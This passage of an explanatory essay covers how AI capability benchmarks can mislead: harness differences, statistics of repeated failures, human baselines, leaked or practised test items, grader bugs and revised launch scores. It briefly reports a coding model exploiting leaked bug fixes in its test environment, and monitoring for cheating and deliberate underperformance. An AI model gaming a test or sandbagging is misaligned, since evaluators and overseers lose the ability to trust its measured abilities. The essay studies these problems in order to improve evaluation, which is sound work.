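The commercial harnesses had some odd effects. Programmers normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user. In a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used up most of its queries on a script that didn't print the results.

METR's harnesses and the commercial ones probably differ less from each other than ARC Prize's two do. They vary in their prompts, tools and planning aids, but they all let a model build on its earlier work, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 harness removed some of that work. The result also doesn't rule out a moderate difference, because estimates of time horizons are so imprecise. METR concludes only that the choice of harness didn't matter hugely for these two models, both released in 2025.

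Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. So changing the harness can affect a model's score on one set of tasks and have no clear effect on another. In EBR-bench, even changing when the harness compacts a session raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

Some settings matter less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of GPT-OSS's answers on GPQA Diamond, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, so chance could explain the whole range. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it reran the test with the same settings.

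### How many failures are enough

Once an evaluator has ruled out these problems, the model may simply have been unlucky. The calculation that requires 29 straight failures to rule out a 10% success rate also shows what a shorter run leaves open. For 20 failures, the highest success rate still possible is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

So 20 straight failures are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. The same calculation gives these limits:

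| Failures in a row | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate still possible | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

For about 20 or more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. These bounds are one-sided, which suits the question of how good the model could be. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 20 failures in 20 attempts goes up to 17%.

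The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model's runs on one item often all end the same way. If they always did, four failures on each of five items would give only as much information as five failures, and the limit would rise from 14% to 45%. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a kind of task should therefore add more items before adding more attempts at each item, although twenty attempts at one item are useful for a claim about that item.

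A model that solves an item on 14% of attempts will solve it at least once in about 95% of batches of 20 attempts, according to the pass@*k* formula. This is much less useful for a market analysis than for a proof that a program can check, because picking out a good analysis from 20 drafts may take as much skill as writing one.

Evaluators can estimate best-of-*k* success without running separate batches. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate is

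1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the single-attempt rate is 10%, and the estimate for the best of four is 37%.

A best-of-*k* score alone doesn't show how often the first attempt works, which matters a lot to someone who needs it to work. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the problems in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs, within four attempts. If the attempts were independent, Astra's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 70% to 99.2%. At 70%, its chance of failing four times in a row would be 0.3^4, or 0.8%.

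More effort per attempt might also help. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at the high effort setting only, because there was too little time to test the maximum. In the same kind of harness, Astra gained 8 points when moved from high to maximum. Opus 5's 30.2% therefore shouldn't be treated as its limit, although it would be wrong to add Astra's 8 points to that score.

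### Whether people succeed under the same conditions

ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same test. People played the same games with the same controls and had no scratch pad or code interpreter. But they could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, which GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do in July's harness. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions than the standard harness is.

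Letting Astra run code makes its test conditions less like those of the human testers. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver that it extended to handle moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no similar tools.

The choice of human baseline also changes how serious a failure looks. ARC-AGI-3's baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. Using the published game records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol's score of 13.3% was far below that, but its score of 38.3% was much closer. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a lower human figure, but its estimate is plausible because only 42% of people's attempts at those games succeeded.

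People and models also need comparable time. The four chess players who reported their times in Epoch AI's human baseline averaged between 2 and 6.8 minutes per puzzle, while the models could write up to a million tokens. The baseline scores of 40% to 75% therefore reflect a few minutes of work per puzzle, and people might do considerably better with an hour.

### Successes that aren't real

An evaluator who investigates only failures will correct errors that lower a score but miss those that raise it. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained each project's full history, including the later changes that fixed the bugs. The Decoder reports that the model had read these fixes. The remedy was to remove them and rerun the test.

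Evaluators can't read every transcript of a long task. In its harness comparison, METR had a language model scan all the runs for cheating, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. This method misses any cheating that the scanner doesn't recognise. A model might also underperform on purpose, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors for both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

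### Errors in the checks themselves

The software evaluators write to make these checks has bugs too. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang reported the errors they had made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. Their method was similar to altering riddles. Rewording a question should leave a model's score roughly the same, while changing its meaning should often change the score. They divided the effect of changing the meaning by the effect of rewording, and took a high ratio as a sign that the model was responding to meaning.

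One of their edits relabelled the answer options. A check of the code that displays the prompts showed that the edit almost always worked. But a different file built the prompts for scoring, and there the edit had no effect on any question in two of the benchmarks. The model would have looked perfectly stable on those benchmarks because its prompts hadn't changed.

Other errors produced scores that looked excellent. One model scored 99% on a test of social bias because the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as correct, and the model chose it almost every time. In another test, the correct answer always came first, and a model that tended to choose early options scored 100%. The researchers also found a program that could extract answers from only 44% of one model's replies, and an uncertainty calculation that treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated.

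Some results remain ambiguous even when the code works. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, asks questions about people from different groups, and a fair model shouldn't change its answer when the group changes. Qwen-2.5-7B's score didn't change at all, but the model got only 34% right on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

Li and colleagues introduced a bug while fixing an earlier problem. They scored a test of toxic language by looking for two possible verdicts among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the software recorded the same default verdict. Rewording the questions therefore didn't change the score, but changing their meaning moved it by 0.2 because the correct answer had changed. Their formula divides the effect of changing the meaning by the effect of rewording, with a minimum denominator of 0.01, so the ratio would have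 been 20, apparently strong evidence that the model understood the questions. They discovered the bug only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

They now propose six conditions that an audit should meet before anyone relies on it:

- The edits reach the text that the software scores, and it can read at least 95% of the answers.
- The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
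- Rewording has enough effect to make the ratio meaningful.
- The uncertainty calculation keeps each question paired with its edited versions.
- The report states whether a change of meaning ought to change the answer.
- Every repair comes with an inspection of the new scores and a test that fails if the bug returns.

None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark met all six conditions, and none could have, because the researchers hadn't fully put the last two into practice. The study covered two models and 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every bug, including the wrong number it produced and how much the repair changed that number. A reader could then see, for example, whether a model's score rose because the harness had been limiting the model or because the repaired grader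 had become too lenient.

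## Protecting the test and dating the claim

Even a sound test becomes weaker evidence once developers know what is in it. They may train on its items, deliberately or by accident, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls "benchleaking". They may also train on thousands of similar tasks, which the paper calls "benchmaxxing".

### Leaked items

Some of the clearest evidence of leaks comes from base models, which have learned from text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them test questions and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and reproduced a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval this way, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base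 were 9% and zero.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak more than hard ones because they are more widely copied. ERNIE's results only partly fit this claim. The model reproduced a third of the main GPQA set, which is hard, but nothing from two much easier tests of common sense.

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items hadn't leaked, so it got about 97% of those right. Either ERNIE can answer such questions without having seen them, or it had seen these too and the word-for-word check missed them.

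An agent's output can also show that it has seen a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check, which it could hardly have guessed. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

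### Practice on similar tasks

Developers can remove exact copies of test items from training data, but reworded versions are much harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found equivalents of 76% of a set of CodeForces programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They also trained models on reworded items from several benchmarks. Scores on items from the same benchmark that the models hadn't trained on rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 or 11 with a realistic amount of contamination. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks.

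The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions with a program, and then train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so a private puzzle would closely resemble one the model had practised on.

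In its results for the year, ARC Prize (2025) said it couldn't tell whether developers had done this intentionally. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, which suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material. That isn't surprising, since the foundation publishes hundreds of puzzles for training. OpenAI trained o3 on that public set, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. None of this shows how much the practice helped, and ARC Prize says it isn't sure.

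The best standard model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026. A 22-point benefit from practice, a rough estimate based on Spiesberger and colleagues' results, would explain less than half of that rise. But a developer that generated millions of puzzles might gain more. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition relied heavily on generated puzzles and reached 24% on fully private tasks with a small model.

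GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on the older format could explain the gap, but the new games also test different skills, and the harness lowered Sol's score on them. Practice probably explains some of the rise in ARC scores, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Testers can look for signs that a model was prepared for a particular test by changing the test's tasks. MaxxBench alters 89 programming tasks from a public benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, but the changes may have made the tasks harder, as with riddles. A stronger sign of targeted preparation would be one model dropping much further than others that had done equally well on the originals.

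### What each protection costs

Researchers usually protect a test by holding out some of its items. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks unpublished. This stops a model from reciting their answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training the model on similar tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on items that were also held out. A private set therefore needs to differ in kind from the published examples, as ARC-AGI-3's is meant to.

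Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find, since outsiders found many of the errors in public benchmarks by reading the items. The owner can let an independent auditor see the items under contract, but readers then have to trust both the owner and the auditor. Epoch AI keeps even the kind of task secret in its Mystery Game Puzzles, so developers don't know what to train for, but readers can't judge what skill the score measures.

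A test can't be kept completely secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send every prompt there. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because a search could reveal a puzzle. The correct answers stay with the tester, but a developer that kept a puzzle could solve it. Testers can avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but only if its weights are public.

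ARC Prize checks for leaks by tracking the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, models may have seen the semi-private tasks. But the gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%, as they have on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has also described the gap in opposite ways. In its April paper, it called the public games easier than the private ones, but in its current policy it calls them harder than the semi-private set.

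New test items avoid some of these problems. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems labelled with their release dates, so testers can choose problems released after a model's training data ends. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had been trained on descriptions of the old flaws, so it built a second set using 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39% on the new one.

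That 61-point drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may be harder. OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. Fresh items are also slow to make. Zheng, Lin and colleagues say that updating a set of human-written coding tasks takes about two months, so a monthly test would need several teams or much simpler items.

Programs and language models can produce new items faster. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of its generated questions and asked three frontier models to fill them in. The models succeeded less often than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation, although the researchers think patterns in some questions still helped. But as with Epoch AI's chess puzzles, a developer with the generator could have its model practise on as many items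 as it wanted.

A tester can also restrict who takes the test and how often. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about 3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points above their average, even if nobody has seen the test questions. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It tests a commercial model only if the company earns more than $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers have less reason to tune a model to one test. Smaller groups can submit open-source systems, but they usually have to publish their scores without verification.

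### Astra's changing scores

These protections don't help if readers can't tell how a developer got its score. OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, then put it back up with some different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for the magazine Fortune:

| Score | First copy | Evening of 3 September | 4 September |
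|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new ExploitBench set | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Fable's scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Sol's score changed by one problem. OpenAI's post later listed Fable at 87.8% again. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

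Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether chance explains the fall in Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card, the technical document released with the model, doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. If there were 100 items, the fall would be about two answers, which could easily be luck, but if there were 10,000, it would be 220 answers, which is too many to be luck.

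Reuel and Hardy suggested that companies rerun tests under different conditions because higher scores are better for marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model's settings and the grading often shift in the last days before a launch. The revisions are weak evidence of manipulation, because some favoured Anthropic, whose scores on a health benchmark rose, and the hallucination rates returned to their original values. But a reader who saw only the evening version would have thought Astra's hallucination rate was half the restored figure.

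Chen wants companies to explain what changed when they revise a score. OpenAI already does this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a dated change log, but not in the launch post. Other companies also publish too little. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that coding scores often come with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling.

OpenAI also states in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". It reported Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% in the published post. Those figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six runs. The switch made little difference there, but choosing the best run matters more for scores in the middle of a scale. If six settings are equally good and chance moves each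 score by 3 points, the best will be about 3.8 points above the average. A company gives itself that advantage when it compares its best of six results with a competitor's single result.

Publishing the score at every effort level avoids this. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 on its index at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum, so readers can compare scores at the setting they would use.

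### Wording a claim about a limit

"AI cannot learn new games" is impossible to check, because it doesn't say which AI, which games or what counts as learning. In March 2026, someone could have written this instead:

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort. It had one run in the standard harness, without tools, and could take at most five times as many actions on each level as the median human. At least two of about ten members of the public had finished each game on their first try.

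This version of the claim covers one model and one set of games, and it doesn't explain the failure. Extending it to frontier models in general requires testing several of them. The foundation tested four, and all scored 0.5% or less.

Leaving out any of these details can mislead readers. If the claim doesn't name the harness, a reader might compare the 0.50% with Astra's September score of 99.9% instead of the comparable figure, 62.7%. The claim should also cite the version of the scoring rules, because the foundation changed its human baseline in April.

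### When the test changes

Benchmarks change after release as their makers fix mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues for maintaining them like software, with numbered versions. It records that Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 tasks from version 2.0. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, pins the exact version of each one because its results depend on the version.

When scores are reported without the test's version number, a harder test can make a model look weaker. OpenAI's launch post lists Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Artificial Analysis now lists 57. The drop is probably due to changes in the test, since The Next Web reports that version 4.2, which came out in between, has harder tasks and more private test sets.

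Rerunning old models on a revised test shows how much of a change in scores comes from the revision. Suppose an old model scored 50% on version 1 and a new one scores 60% on version 2. If the old model scores 58% on version 2, only 2 of the 10 points come from the new model. Epoch AI ran this kind of check when it banned a card from EBR-bench. Testers should rerun old models promptly, because developers eventually withdraw them.

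### When to retire a claim

Researchers who claim a capability limit should state in advance what result would make the claim outdated. The March claim could have included the condition "until a publicly available model scores at least 50% on the same games in the standard harness". It would then have held in July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but not after Astra scored 62.7% in September. Fixing the threshold early keeps sceptics from raising it after each new model and enthusiasts from announcing a breakthrough at the first improvement.

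After Astra's success, a claim about frontier models no longer holds, but it is still true that Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March. If Opus 4.6 itself did well in a better general-purpose harness, that score would still be correct, but it would no longer be evidence that the model couldn't learn the games. If the games turned out to be broken, the author should withdraw the claim altogether.

How much evidence it takes to disprove a claim about a model's limits depends on the claim's wording. One genuine success is enough to disprove "the model never solves this". If the claim is that a model succeeds at most 10% of the time, two or three successes in 20 attempts could easily be luck, and it takes five to contradict the claim with 95% confidence. The successes should also come from items the model is unlikely to have trained on. Astra's perfect score on the original ExploitBench isn't enough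 to disprove a claim about newly discovered flaws, because it scored 39% on those.
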